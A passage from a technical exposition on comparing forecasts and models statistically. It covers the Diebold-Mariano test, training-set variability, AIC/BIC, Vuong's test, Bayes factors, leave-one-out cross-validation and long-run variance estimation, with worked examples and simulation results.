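The failure is easiest to interpret when the two methods are identical. Suppose two forecasters each use a normal density with variance 1 and estimate its mean from their own 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The methods are equally good, and each has a held-out log likelihood that is on average 0.005 nats per observation lower than it would be with the true mean.

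Say the first forecaster's estimate is 0.05 and the second's is 0.15. Then

d_t = 0.01 − 0.1y_t.

The first fitted density is 0.00125 nats from the truth and the second is 0.01125, so d_t has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1. The test statistic is therefore centred on 0.01√n/0.1 = 0.1√n. At n = 400 the centre is 2, and the test rejects in about half of all held-out samples. At n = 10,000 the centre is 10, and rejection is practically certain.

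The rejection is correct about the two fitted densities, because the first is closer to the truth and will keep scoring better on new data. But it does not show that the first forecaster has a better method, because if both collected another 100 observations and refitted, the second would be just as likely to come out ahead.

How often this happens can be worked out exactly. For any two estimates, the mean of d_t divided by its standard deviation is, apart from the sign, the average of the two estimates. Over repeated training sets that average is normal with variance 1/(2R). The statistic is therefore normal with mean zero and variance 1 + n/(2R), if we ignore the error in estimating s. With R = 100:

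| Held-out observations | Standard deviation of the statistic | Rejections at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 6% |
| 100 | 1.22 | 11% |
| 400 | 1.73 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 7.14 | 78% |

The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test is approximately valid for comparing the methods only when the held-out sample is much smaller than the training sample. In this example, dividing the statistic by √(1 + n/(2R)) could correct the test, but only because the example is simple enough that we know how the estimates vary. Such a formula is usually unavailable for a neural network or a large regression with selected variables.

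Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, draw the same distinction for machine learning, between how good a particular fitted model is and how well an algorithm learns from training sets of a given size. The first is easy to assess with a reasonably large holdout set. They prove that assumption-free tests of the second face fundamental limits when data are scarce, and that similar limits apply to comparing algorithms. Assuming that the algorithm is stable, so that small changes to the training data have little effect on its predictions, helps only when it is so stable that its fitted models are essentially the same whatever training data it receives.

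Whether to compare two fitted models or the methods that produced them depends on how the result will be used. A company that will deploy one of two fitted models without retraining it needs to compare those two fits, and the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test on a single validation set is appropriate. A company that retrains its model every month needs to compare the methods, as does someone reading a paper concluding that one kind of model predicts better than another.

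### What repeated training adds

To learn about methods, one has to see how much the result varies with the training data. Suppose a researcher draws m independent pairs of training sets, fits both methods each time, and scores every pair of fits on the same n independent held-out observations. The variance of the overall average difference is

T/m + V/n + I/(mn).

T is the variance, across pairs of training sets, of the true expected score difference. V is the variance, across held-out observations, of the score difference averaged over all possible training sets. I is the remaining variance, which is specific to one pair of fits and one observation. With a single pair (m = 1), s²/n estimates (V + I)/n and omits T.

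For the two forecasters with equal methods, T is 0.0001, V is zero and I is 0.02. With one training run each and 400 held-out observations, the variance of the average difference is 0.0001 + 0.02/400 = 0.00015, three times the variance implied by the ordinary standard error. Repeating the training 20 times would reduce the true standard error from 0.012 nats to 0.0027, and T could be estimated from the spread of the 20 averages.

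Retraining is necessary even with unlimited held-out data. With this value of T, a researcher would still need about 31 pairs of training sets to detect a true difference of 0.005 nats between two methods at 80% power. More retraining also cannot make up for too little held-out data, because V/n does not fall as m rises. In most real comparisons V is not zero, since one method does systematically better on some kinds of observation and worse on others.

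Some researchers repeat the training with new random seeds, which change the starting values or the order of the data but not the data themselves. This measures only part of T. The result applies only to the two methods trained on that one training set, and different data might reverse it.

Independent training sets are often hard to obtain, so researchers often reuse one data set by cross-validation. They divide it into several parts, hold out each part in turn, and train on the rest, which gives one score difference per observation. The usual formula for a standard error is unsuitable for these differences because the training sets overlap heavily. With ten parts, any two training sets share eight ninths of their observations.

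Using a single training split may do little harm when evaluating one method, but it matters much more when comparing two. In the earlier example of two forecasters, with a single split and n = R = 100, variation due to the training set adds only 1% to the variance of one forecaster's average log score, because most of that variance comes from the outcomes. Taking the difference between the two forecasters' scores cancels most of the shared noise from the outcomes but not the estimation errors, so variation due to the training set adds 50% to the variance of the difference. That percentage stays the same if n and R grow together.

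*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) proves that this kind of problem affects soft-thresholding and the lasso, two well-known ways of shrinking a regression's coefficients and setting the small ones to zero. Each method can be stable on its own, but the difference between two such methods is unstable relative to its own small variance. The usual cross-validation intervals for the difference in test error are then far too narrow. The paper recommends checking relative stability before using such intervals, and leaves open whether relative instability always makes them invalid.

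The same failure appears with log scores in the simplest nested comparison. Let the N observations be standard normal, let B be the standard normal density, and let A centre its density on the average of the other N − 1 observations, so that each observation is held out once. Let Z be √N times the sample mean, which is also standard normal. In a large sample, the total score difference differs from the total expected difference for the fitted models by about Z² − 1 nats, while its usual standard error is about |Z|. When Z is close to zero, the standard error is therefore close to zero, but the error is still about one nat. A nominal 95% interval misses the true difference about 34% of the time, and a larger sample does not reduce that rate.

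In cross-validation with three or more parts, any two training sets overlap, however large the sample. Rolling windows can also overlap, but windows of length R that start at least R steps apart share no observations, so a long enough series contains many separate training sets.

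## Holding data out or using the whole sample

The methods described so far score each forecast on an outcome that was not used to fit the model. Diebold thinks this is usually the wrong way to choose between models. Unlike someone judging survey forecasts, a researcher who has both models and all the data can fit the models to the whole sample, and Diebold argues that discarding part of it must have a drawback.

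### The price of splitting

The simplest case is a pair of nested linear regressions with normal errors, where the larger one is correct. The F-test compares their squared errors over the full sample, and it is the most powerful of the tests that don't favour some directions of departure from the null over others. For other nested models, the likelihood ratio test has a similar optimality in large samples. It doubles the amount by which the larger model's total log likelihood exceeds the smaller's, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter.

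Suppose 200 independent outcomes are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and variance 1. Model B fixes the mean at zero and model A estimates it. The likelihood ratio test on all 200 outcomes rejects B in 81% of samples. If the researcher instead fits A to the first 100 outcomes and scores both models on the other 100, a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level favours A in only 27%, although the fitted A forecasts better on average. Most of the shortfall comes from A's estimation error, which lowers its held-out scores. Clark and West's adjustment corrects for this and raises the figure to 62%. The remaining gap, from 62% to 81%, comes from using half the outcomes only for fitting.

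### AIC and BIC

Full-sample methods have to deal with overfitting in some other way, since a larger nested model always fits its own training data at least as well. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment* (2015), a published reply to Diebold, work out the size of the problem for a regression with k coefficients and errors of variance 1. Let a_1, …, a_k be independent standard normal variables that measure how far chance pulls each estimate from its true value. On the training data, the fitted model's total squared error is lower than the true model's by

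Σ a_j².

On a fresh sample of the same size with the same predictors, it is higher by

Σ a_j² − 2 Σ a_j b_j,

where the b_j are the fresh sample's own chance effects. The b_j are independent of the a_j, so the last sum averages zero. The fitted model therefore beats the truth by k units of squared error on average in sample, and loses to it by k units out of sample. A unit of squared error is half a nat here, so the total log score falls by k nats on average between the old data and the new.

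The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, subtracts those k nats. Its usual form is

AIC = 2k − 2 log L,

where L is the maximized likelihood, and the researcher picks the model with the smallest value. That is the same as picking the largest log L − k. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC (Diebold calls it SIC, after Schwarz), has a heavier penalty that grows with the sample size N:

BIC = k log N − 2 log L.

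In a linear regression, using AIC or BIC amounts to multiplying the in-sample mean squared error by a factor. With 100 observations and five parameters, the factor is 1.11 for AIC and 1.26 for BIC.

If the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, BIC selects it with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. AIC lacks this property because it adds a single useless parameter whenever doing so raises the log likelihood by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time however large the sample is. For BIC the figure is 3% at N = 100 and 0.2% at N = 10,000. AIC's advantage is efficiency, which means that when the truth is not among the candidates and the list of candidates grows with the sample, AIC picks the sequence of models that comes closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Diebold finds efficiency more compelling because the true process is surely never on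 the list.

### Vuong's test

AIC and BIC rank models but don't show whether the difference in scores could be due to chance. Quang Vuong's *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989) introduces a test for this. It uses per-observation differences in log likelihood, as the Diebold-Mariano test does here, but fits and scores the models on the same data.

The researcher first fits both models to all N observations by maximum likelihood, and then computes for each observation

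Λ_i = log f_A(y_i; θ̂_A) − log f_B(y_i; θ̂_B).

The test statistic is

√N × mean(Λ) / ω̂, where ω̂² = (1/N) Σ (Λ_i − mean(Λ))²,

and the test compares it with a standard normal distribution. The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally far from the truth at their pseudo-true parameters, which is also West's null hypothesis. As in West's test, fitting by maximum likelihood makes a correction for estimation error unnecessary. Overfitting shifts the total difference by a roughly fixed number of nats, while the random variation in the total grows with √N and eventually swamps it.

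We can treat the eight observations from the first worked example as a full sample and fit a normal density and a Laplace density to them, both centred on zero. The normal's estimated standard deviation is 1.12, and the Laplace's estimated mean absolute value is 0.94. The normal's log likelihood is higher by 0.094 nats per observation, ω̂ is 0.205, and the statistic is √8 × 0.094 / 0.205 = 1.29, with a p-value of about 0.20. Each model has one fitted parameter, so overfitting doesn't give either much advantage over the other.

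Like West's test, Vuong's fails if the two models coincide at their pseudo-true parameters, because the variance is then zero. For models that might coincide, Vuong proposed a preliminary test of zero variance, which compares Nω̂² with a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The researcher runs the main test only if the preliminary test rejects.

Shi (2014), in *A Nondegenerate Vuong Test*, shows that both versions of the test can reject a true null hypothesis too often, even in a large sample. Her example compares a regression with 15 predictors to a regression with one predictor on 1,000 observations, and the null hypothesis is true. When all the predictors are useless, the one-step test rejects 32% of the time instead of 5%. When each set of predictors explains about 1.5% of the variance of the outcome, the rejection rate is 15% with or without the preliminary test.

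Overfitting explains the first figure. The larger model has 14 more parameters, which give it an average advantage of 7 nats. The standard error of the total difference is only about 4 nats, so the statistic is centred near 1.75 instead of zero. Shi's test removes this bias, adjusts the variance and takes its critical values from a simulation. She also describes a method by Schennach and Wilhelm that keeps the normal critical values by splitting the sample, and finds it less powerful than hers, as Diebold would predict.

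Subtracting the AIC penalty from the total would not centre Vuong's statistic on zero either. The penalty of 14 nats would turn the larger model's average advantage of 7 into a deficit of 7, which is how much lower the fitted larger model's log likelihood would be, on average, on 1,000 new observations. AIC estimates how well the fitted models will predict, whereas Vuong's null hypothesis concerns the models at their limiting parameters.

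### Bayes factors as sums of predictive scores

A Bayesian compares two models by their marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the density it gives to the whole data set, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. The ratio of the two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and multiplying it by the prior odds of the models gives their posterior odds. This method is more closely related to scoring held-out data than Diebold suggests. He contrasts the two and counts the Bayesian comparison as another full-sample method.

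By the definition of conditional probability, a model's predictive density for observation t, given the earlier ones, is

p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) = p(y_1, …, y_t) / p(y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Multiply these ratios together from t = 1 to N, and each numerator cancels the next denominator. Taking logarithms leaves

log p(y_1, …, y_N) = Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}), summing over t from 1 to N.

The log marginal likelihood is therefore the sum of one-step-ahead log scores. The first forecast uses only the prior, and each later one uses all the data up to that point. If a researcher trains the models on the first R observations and then updates them after every outcome, the held-out log score is the same sum without its first R terms.

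Those terms contain evidence, but they also depend heavily on the prior. Let the outcomes be normal with variance 1 and a true mean of zero. Model B fixes the mean at zero, and model A gives it a normal prior centred on zero. These are the average contributions to the log Bayes factor in favour of A, in nats:

| Prior standard deviation of the mean | Observations 1 to 100 | Observations 101 to 200 |
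|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.81 | −0.34 |
| 10 | −4.11 | −0.35 |

Widening the prior makes the full Bayes factor ten times less favourable to A. Almost all of this change comes from the first hundred observations, because after that the data outweigh either prior. Starting the comparison at observation 101 therefore discards useful information if the prior is well founded, but a researcher who chose a wide prior for convenience may still prefer to start there.

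The sum also explains the BIC penalty. A useless parameter loses about 1/(2t) nats on a forecast made from t observations, and these losses add up to roughly ½ log N over the sample. If scoring starts after observation R, they add up to ½ log(1 + n/R), as in McCracken's limit for recursive estimation. If the held-out share of the data stays constant as the sample grows, this total stays constant too, like the AIC penalty. If the researcher holds out nearly everything, it grows with log N, like the BIC penalty. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, cite theorems to the same effect. Choosing the model with the smaller held-out error behaves like AIC when the held-out share is constant (Inoue and Kilian, 2006), and selects the true model in the long run, as BIC does, when nearly everything is held out (Wei, 1992).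 Diebold accepts Wei's result but sees little use for it, since BIC has the same property and takes less work.

A Bayes factor, like the likelihood ratio in the eight-observation example, has no standard error and measures the evidence on the assumption that one of the models is true. Diebold acknowledges this assumption.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses almost all the data for fitting and all of it for scoring. For each observation, a Bayesian computes the predictive density given the other N − 1, and adds up the logarithms:

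Σ log p(y_i | y_{−i}),

where y_{−i} is the data without observation i. For two models, the differences between the terms are again paired. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) estimates the standard error of their sum by the usual formula, √N times the standard deviation of the differences. In one of its examples the total difference is 10.2 nats with a standard error of 5.1, a ratio of 2. It warns against using cross-validation to pick one model from a large number, because the winner's score will be too high. A plot of the individual differences can also reveal the source of a lead. In a comparison of models for whether households would switch wells, the lead came from 10 to 15 households that had stayed with wells high in arsenic, for which one model predicted badly.

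As with other forms of cross-validation, the overlap between training sets undermines this formula. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, cite a theorem that no estimator of the variance is unbiased in general, and report that the usual standard error is often too small. They find it unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when neither model fits outliers in the data, or when the sample is small. In simulated regressions with 128 observations and two models that predicted almost equally well, the estimated difference had a strong negative correlation with the true one, so cross-validation tended to favour a model most in the samples where the fitted model was worst.

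The nested example from the end of the previous section, in which B is the true density and A estimates its mean, shows how this can happen. With Z again equal to √N times the sample mean, the fitted A would trail B by Z²/2 nats on average on N new observations, so the true difference is −Z²/2. In a large sample, the leave-one-out estimate is

Z²/2 − 1.

Both quantities average −½, so the method is right on average. But a sample mean far from zero makes A worse and its estimated score better, and the correlation between estimate and truth is exactly −1. Z² has the same skewed distribution at every sample size, and Sivula and colleagues likewise find that the skewness can persist as the sample grows without limit. (The estimate is also the gain in log likelihood minus one nat, so leave-one-out and AIC make the same choice here.)

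How much this matters depends on the purpose. Sivula and colleagues point out that choosing the wrong model does little harm when the two predict almost equally well, though the method cannot reliably distinguish a tiny difference from none. For outliers, they advise checking and improving the models before comparing them. With few observations, the method cannot reliably detect small differences.

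Computation adds further error. Refitting a Bayesian model N times is slow, so software usually fits it once and reweights the simulated parameter values, each in inverse proportion to the density it gives to the left-out observation. If that observation is influential, a few values can receive nearly all the weight. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) checked the common methods in 100 runs on each of 37 combinations of models and data. They conclude that the standard smoothed version of this reweighting method is trustworthy only if Pareto-k̂, a diagnostic of how heavy the tail of the weights is, stays below 0.7 for every observation.

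Even full refitting can fail, for instance when a normal model has to predict one extreme outlier. The popular software also tends to understate the error of the total, because it combines the errors of the N terms as if they were independent, although all the terms come from the same simulated values. More computing reduces these errors but not the uncertainty about new data.

Leave-one-out scores suit exchangeable data better than time series. In a time series, most of the predictions would use outcomes from later dates, which a real forecaster would not have.

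### Searching over models and split points

Hansen and Timmermann's main argument for holding data out is that searching through many models is then less likely to produce a false discovery. In sample, estimation error makes a larger model look better, and trying many models raises the chance of a spurious success. Out of sample, the same error makes the larger model look worse.

They measured the difference in 100,000 simulated runs, each with 50 observations and an outcome unrelated to any predictor. In each run, a researcher tries every regression that uses exactly k of K candidate predictors. A false win occurs when at least one of these regressions reduces the total squared error, relative to the true model with no predictors, by more than the 5% critical value of a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. For the out-of-sample comparison, they estimated the coefficients on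 a separate sample of the same size.

In sample, a single model wins 5% of the time by design. With 25 candidates, the rate exceeds 70% for each k from one to four. For k = 1, the rate is 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72%, because each candidate has an independent 5% chance of winning. Out of sample, a single useless predictor wins only about 0.6% of the time. With k = 4, the false-win rate does not reach 5% until the pool contains 20 candidates, which means searching 4,845 models.

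The simulation counts a win when the gain in squared error is large enough, rather than when the Diebold-Mariano statistic is significant, so the percentages don't carry over directly to the test. Hansen and Timmermann also note that the protection depends on using ordinary critical values. Clark and West's adjustment gives up much of that protection to gain power. Diebold grants that held-out comparisons may be harder to trick in small samples, though certainly not impossible.

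Splitting the data also lets a researcher try several dates for the end of the training period and report the most favourable one. Hansen and Timmermann found that this can more than quadruple a 5% rejection rate for simple linear regressions. Other econometricians have developed tests that remain valid after such a search, but Diebold points out that they lose power.

The same reasoning applies to a validation set already used for tuning. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, keeps the one with the best validation score, and tests it against a fixed baseline on the same validation set. If all 20 are exactly as good as the baseline and their test statistics are independent, the best statistic will average 1.87 instead of zero, and the chosen version will appear significantly better than the baseline 40% of the time instead of 2.5%. Versions of one model usually make similar predictions,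 which makes their statistics correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the rate falls to about 8%, still roughly three times what it should be. Tuning the baseline just as thoroughly would offset much of the bias, but a fresh test set, used once after all the choices are final, avoids it.

### Learning when a model works

Diebold cautiously accepts that held-out comparisons still have a role. Full-sample tests may show that one model is closer to the truth overall, but period-by-period forecasts can show when and why it did better. He cites a study in which Rapach and colleagues used such forecasts to argue that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions. For economic series that agencies later revise, a fair reconstruction of past forecasts has to use the figures available at each date, and Diebold complains that researchers rarely do this.

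Hansen and Timmermann put more weight on this role, particularly when relationships change over time and a method works in some periods and fails in others. They recommend reporting in-sample and out-of-sample results together. If a model predicts well out of sample but fits poorly in sample, its good predictions are probably due to chance.

### Choosing a model by the test

After holding data out, a forecaster must still decide whether to use the model that scored better on it or to require a significant lead first. Testing at the 5% level limits how often a researcher reports a difference that does not exist. Someone who must use one of the two models has no such reason to favour the simpler one, since wrongly keeping it can do as much harm as wrongly abandoning it.

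Costantini and Kunst simulated both strategies with squared-error loss. In their main design, the outcome depended on its own previous value and on the previous random shock, and the simpler of the two forecasting models left out the shock. Each model forecast the second half of the series one step at a time, and the strategies then chose a model for the next observation. With 50 observations, requiring a significant Diebold-Mariano statistic, using bootstrap critical values, improved the forecasts if the simpler model was true or nearly true. With 100 observations, most of the benefit was gone. With normal critical values, which are wrong for nested models, the strategy kept the simpler model far too often. Picking the model with the smaller error already behaved like a test at roughly the 20% level. AIC did about as well as the best strategy and took a fraction of the computing time.

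The other designs gave mixed results. When neither model was nested in the other and the series had 100 observations, the test with normal critical values generally improved the forecasts, while bootstrapping usually made them worse. In a design imitating the growth of US output, adding the test improved the forecast in 122 or 123 of 1,000 series of length 100 and worsened it in about as many. At length 200, it improved the forecast in 106 and worsened it in 118.

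For simulated UK inflation, adding the test lowered the mean squared error from 0.183 to 0.181 with 100 observations and from 0.191 to 0.183 with 200, although Costantini and Kunst call this a deterioration in their closing summary. The error fell because the test nearly always kept the simpler model, which was the better one. They conclude that, across the four designs, adding a significance test "fails to systematically improve predictive accuracy".

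## Estimating the variance under dependence and in small samples

When the held-out observations form a time series, the standard error of the mean score difference depends on how strongly each difference is correlated with earlier ones. The researcher has to estimate these correlations from the same observations, and with 40 quarters of data the choice of estimator can determine the test's result.

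### Why neighbouring score differences are alike

Forecasts made more than one step ahead cover overlapping periods. Someone who predicts unemployment a year ahead every quarter makes four forecasts before seeing how the first turned out, and an unexpected recession in that time can make all four inaccurate.

Suppose the error of an h-step forecast is the sum of h independent shocks of equal variance, one for each period between forecast and outcome. Errors k periods apart share h − k shocks, so their correlation is 1 − k/h, which reaches zero at lag h. If the two densities are normal with the same variance and a constant gap between their means, d_t is linear in the error and has the same autocorrelations, so its long-run variance is h times its ordinary variance. If the densities are normal with the same mean but different variances, d_t depends on the squared error, and with normal shocks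 its autocorrelations are the squares of the error's autocorrelations. For h = 4, the long-run variance is then 2.75 times the ordinary variance, compared with 4 times when only the means differ.

Persistent forecast errors also make the loss differences autocorrelated, even when the forecast periods don't overlap. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compares the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no change. For current-quarter unemployment from 2007 to 2016, the no-change forecast's errors had a first-order autocorrelation of 0.70, since a forecast of no change is too low quarter after quarter while unemployment is rising. The survey's errors had a first-order autocorrelation of only 0.26, but the differences in squared error between the two forecasts had autocorrelations of 0.67 at the first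 lag and 0.30 at the second.

Score differences between density forecasts can also be autocorrelated. In *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022) compared a European Central Bank survey, whose respondents give probabilities for ranges of the outcome, with a normal distribution fitted to past data. For euro-area unemployment a year ahead, the first-order autocorrelation of the score differences was 0.82 with a ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for ranges, and 0.54 with a quadratic score. They did not use the log score.

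Shared shocks are a third cause. A financial crisis can make outcomes volatile for months, and a density that is too narrow will then keep scoring lower than a wider one until the crisis passes.

### What correlation does to the statistic

The long-run variance, as derived earlier, is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the autocovariances. Suppose the correlation between two differences shrinks by a factor ρ with each step between them, so that γ(k) = ρᵏγ(0). Then

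ω² = γ(0) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = γ(0) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.5 the long-run variance is 3γ(0), so n observations estimate the mean only as precisely as n/3 independent ones would. If using s/√n as the standard error gives a statistic of 3, with a p-value of 0.003, correcting for the dependence divides the statistic by √3, which gives 1.73 and a p-value of 0.08. For ρ = 0.8 the long-run variance is 9γ(0), and the corrected statistic is 1.

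The later lags account for much of this. If the correlation were 0.5 at the first lag and zero afterwards, the variance would only double and the statistic would be 2.12.

### The truncated sum

Diebold and Mariano's estimator adds up the sample autocovariances to lag h − 1:

ω̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 Σ γ̂(k), summing over k from 1 to h − 1,

where γ̂(k) = (1/n) Σ (d_t − mean(d)) × (d_{t−k} − mean(d)).

The formula stops there because the errors of an optimal h-step forecast are uncorrelated from lag h onwards. Real forecasts are rarely optimal, as the unemployment example shows. For one-step and current-period forecasts, the formula includes no autocovariances.

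The estimate can also be negative, although a variance cannot. Deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so the estimate would be exactly zero for any data if we included all n − 1 lags. As lags are added, the running total starts at γ̂(0) and ends at zero, and it can fall below zero in between.

This happens in the earlier example with eight observations if we treat them as a time series. The sample variance is 0.270 (dividing by n), and the first two autocovariances are −0.119 and −0.031. For one-step forecasts, the statistic is 1.20. If the forecasts were two steps ahead, the variance estimate would fall to 0.032 and the statistic would rise to 3.47. If they were three steps ahead, the estimate would be −0.029 and the statistic would be undefined. The small positive estimate is arguably more dangerous than the negative one, because software reports the resulting 3.47 without a warning.

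Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, counted them in 10,000 simulated samples for each combination of n and h, using squared errors. With equally accurate forecasts and no serial correlation, these percentages of the estimates were negative:

| n | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 | h = 6 |
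|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.4 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 12.0 | 21.7 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Strong positive correlation made negative estimates less common, but at n = 16 and h = 6, 12.1% of estimates were still negative. In a simulation modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts made three years ahead, about a third of the estimates were negative.

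Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test always rejects the null hypothesis. With n = 8 and h = 6, a nominal 10% test using this rule rejected a true null hypothesis 47% of the time. Never rejecting when the estimate is negative is safer, but the test still rejected a true null hypothesis up to 16% of the time in other settings.

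### The small-sample factor

Even a positive truncated estimate is too small on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the data than the true mean does. For independent differences, we can calculate the bias exactly. The expected value of γ̂(0) is γ(0) × (1 − 1/n), and that of γ̂(k) is −γ(0) × (n − k)/n². Adding these up gives

E[ω̂²] = γ(0) × (n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n.

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying the Diebold-Mariano statistic by the square root of this factor,

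√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n),

and comparing the result with Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For h = 1 the factor is √((n − 1)/n), which turns the statistic into that of the ordinary t-test. For n = 40 and h = 4 it is √(33.3/40) = 0.912. The critical value for a two-sided 5% test rises from 1.96 to 2.02, so the unadjusted statistic has to exceed 2.02/0.912 = 2.22.

The factor is quick to compute, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it is only approximate when the differences are correlated, it cannot correct a negative variance estimate, and it does not help if the correlation extends beyond lag h − 1.

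### Bartlett weights and the choice of bandwidth

Bartlett's estimator gives less weight to longer lags:

ω̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/M) × γ̂(k), summing over k from 1 to M − 1.

M is called the bandwidth. The formula is equivalent to adding up every run of M neighbouring deviations (with zeros beyond the ends of the sample), squaring each total, and dividing the sum of the squares by nM. The estimate cannot be negative because a sum of squares cannot be negative. For the eight observations with M = 3, the estimate is 0.091 and the statistic is 2.07.

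However, the weights shrink real autocovariances as well as noise. In the example with ρ = 0.5, where the long-run variance is 3γ(0), the weighted sum of the true autocovariances is 2.06γ(0) for M = 4 and 2.56γ(0) for M = 9. A larger bandwidth reduces this bias but adds autocovariances that are poorly estimated.

Some rules set M from the sample size alone. A common one, attributed to Newey and West, rounds up 4 × (n/100)^(2/9), which gives 4 for n = 40 and 7 for n = 1,000. Data-driven rules also use the estimated autocorrelations. With n = 100, Donald Andrews's method sets M at about 3 if the first-order autocorrelation is 0.2 and about 6 if it is 0.5. These rules are designed to minimize the mean squared error of the variance estimate, which does not necessarily give the most reliable test. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse tried automatic bandwidths with another set of weights and found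 no improvement on the better of their other methods.

A large bandwidth also makes the test sensitive to changes in the mean. Suppose A's expected lead is μ + δ in the first half of the sample and μ − δ in the second. Every autocovariance at a short lag then contains an extra δ², and since the Bartlett weights sum to M, the variance estimate rises by roughly Mδ². Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the estimate diverges as the sample grows, and the test eventually almost never rejects a true null hypothesis of equal average accuracy. It can also lose power to detect a real difference.

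### Critical values that allow for a noisy variance

The standard theory assumes that M becomes a negligible share of n as n grows, so that ω̂ converges to ω. In a sample of 40 with M = 9, the bandwidth is 22.5% of the sample and ω̂ is very noisy. When ω̂ happens to be too small, the test statistic is large, and normal critical values don't account for this.

Fixed-smoothing asymptotics treats the bandwidth as a fixed share b = M/n even as n grows. In this theory ω̂ never converges, so the statistic's limiting distribution includes the randomness of the denominator and has fatter tails than the normal. The econometricians Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang worked out the distribution in 2005. For Bartlett weights and a two-sided 5% test, their approximate critical value is

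1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

For n = 40, the critical value is 2.26 with M = 4, 2.41 with M = 6 and 2.64 with M = 9. If M equals n, it is 4.81. For the eight observations with M = 3, it is 3.10, so their statistic of 2.07 is no longer significant.

A related method takes its critical values from the t-table. It multiplies the score differences by sine and cosine waves that complete 1, 2, …, m cycles over the sample and adds up the products. With suitable scaling, each of these 2m sums is approximately normal with mean zero and variance ω² as long as the waves are slow. The sums are also nearly independent of one another and of the sample mean. The average of their squares therefore estimates ω², and the statistic has a t-distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone recommend rounding down the cube root of n to get m. For n = 40, m is 3, which gives six degrees of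 freedom and a critical value of 2.45.

### How well the methods work

Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, an R package for forecast comparison, tested the methods on McCracken's simulated tie between a forecast of zero and a rolling average, where the differences are correlated well beyond lag h − 1. These are the percentages of samples of 75 in which nominal 5% tests rejected, averaged over four lengths of the training window:

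| Variance estimate | Critical values | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated sum | Normal | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Truncated sum with small-sample factor | t(n − 1) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Bartlett, M = 4 | Normal | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Bartlett, M = 12 | Normal | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| Bartlett, M = 12 | Fixed-smoothing | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The last two rows use the same statistic. Increasing the bandwidth without changing the critical values made the test worse at short horizons. Only changing both worked at every horizon.

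Coroneo and Iacone reached a similar conclusion for one-step forecasts with autocorrelated errors. With 120 held-out observations and an autocorrelation of 0.8 in the noise that drives the outcome, a 5% test using the plain sample variance rejected a true null hypothesis 13% of the time, while the fixed-smoothing tests stayed near 5%. In very small samples, the correction reduces the excess rejections but does not eliminate them. In Coroneo and colleagues' simulations of density forecasts, with 40 observations and dependence lasting three periods, it lowered the rejection rate of a one-sided 5% test from 11.6% to 7.5% with Bartlett weights and from 9.1% to 6.2% with the sine and cosine method.

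It is less clear whether the more reliable test has lower power. Shin and Schor adjusted every test to reject a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time and then compared their power. With 1,000 observations and h = 1, the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test detected a real difference in 81% of samples, and the truncated-sum test did so in 75%. With 75 observations, both did so in fewer than 13%. They conclude that the better size control does not meaningfully reduce power.

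That holds in their design, where even one-step differences are autocorrelated. In Harvey and colleagues' one-step simulations, the differences were independent, and the ordinary test did better than the sine and cosine method because estimating a correlation that isn't there wastes information. Its power was 82% against 66% for 16 observations and 70% against 64% for 64 observations. For h = 6 and 16 observations, the sine and cosine method did better, with a power of 63% against 44% for the truncated sum with negative estimates counted as non-rejections. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend the ordinary test with the small-sample factor for one-step forecasts and the sine and cosine method for longer horizons. The advice for one-step forecasts is sound only if the score differences are uncorrelated, so their autocorrelations should be checked first.

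### When the conclusion depends on the bandwidth

In Coroneo and Iacone's unemployment comparison, the choice of variance estimator changes the conclusion. The statistic computed from the sample variance alone was 2.83, which would be strong evidence that the professional forecasters beat the no-change forecast. With Bartlett weights and M = 6, it was 1.81, below even the 10% fixed-smoothing critical value of 1.98.

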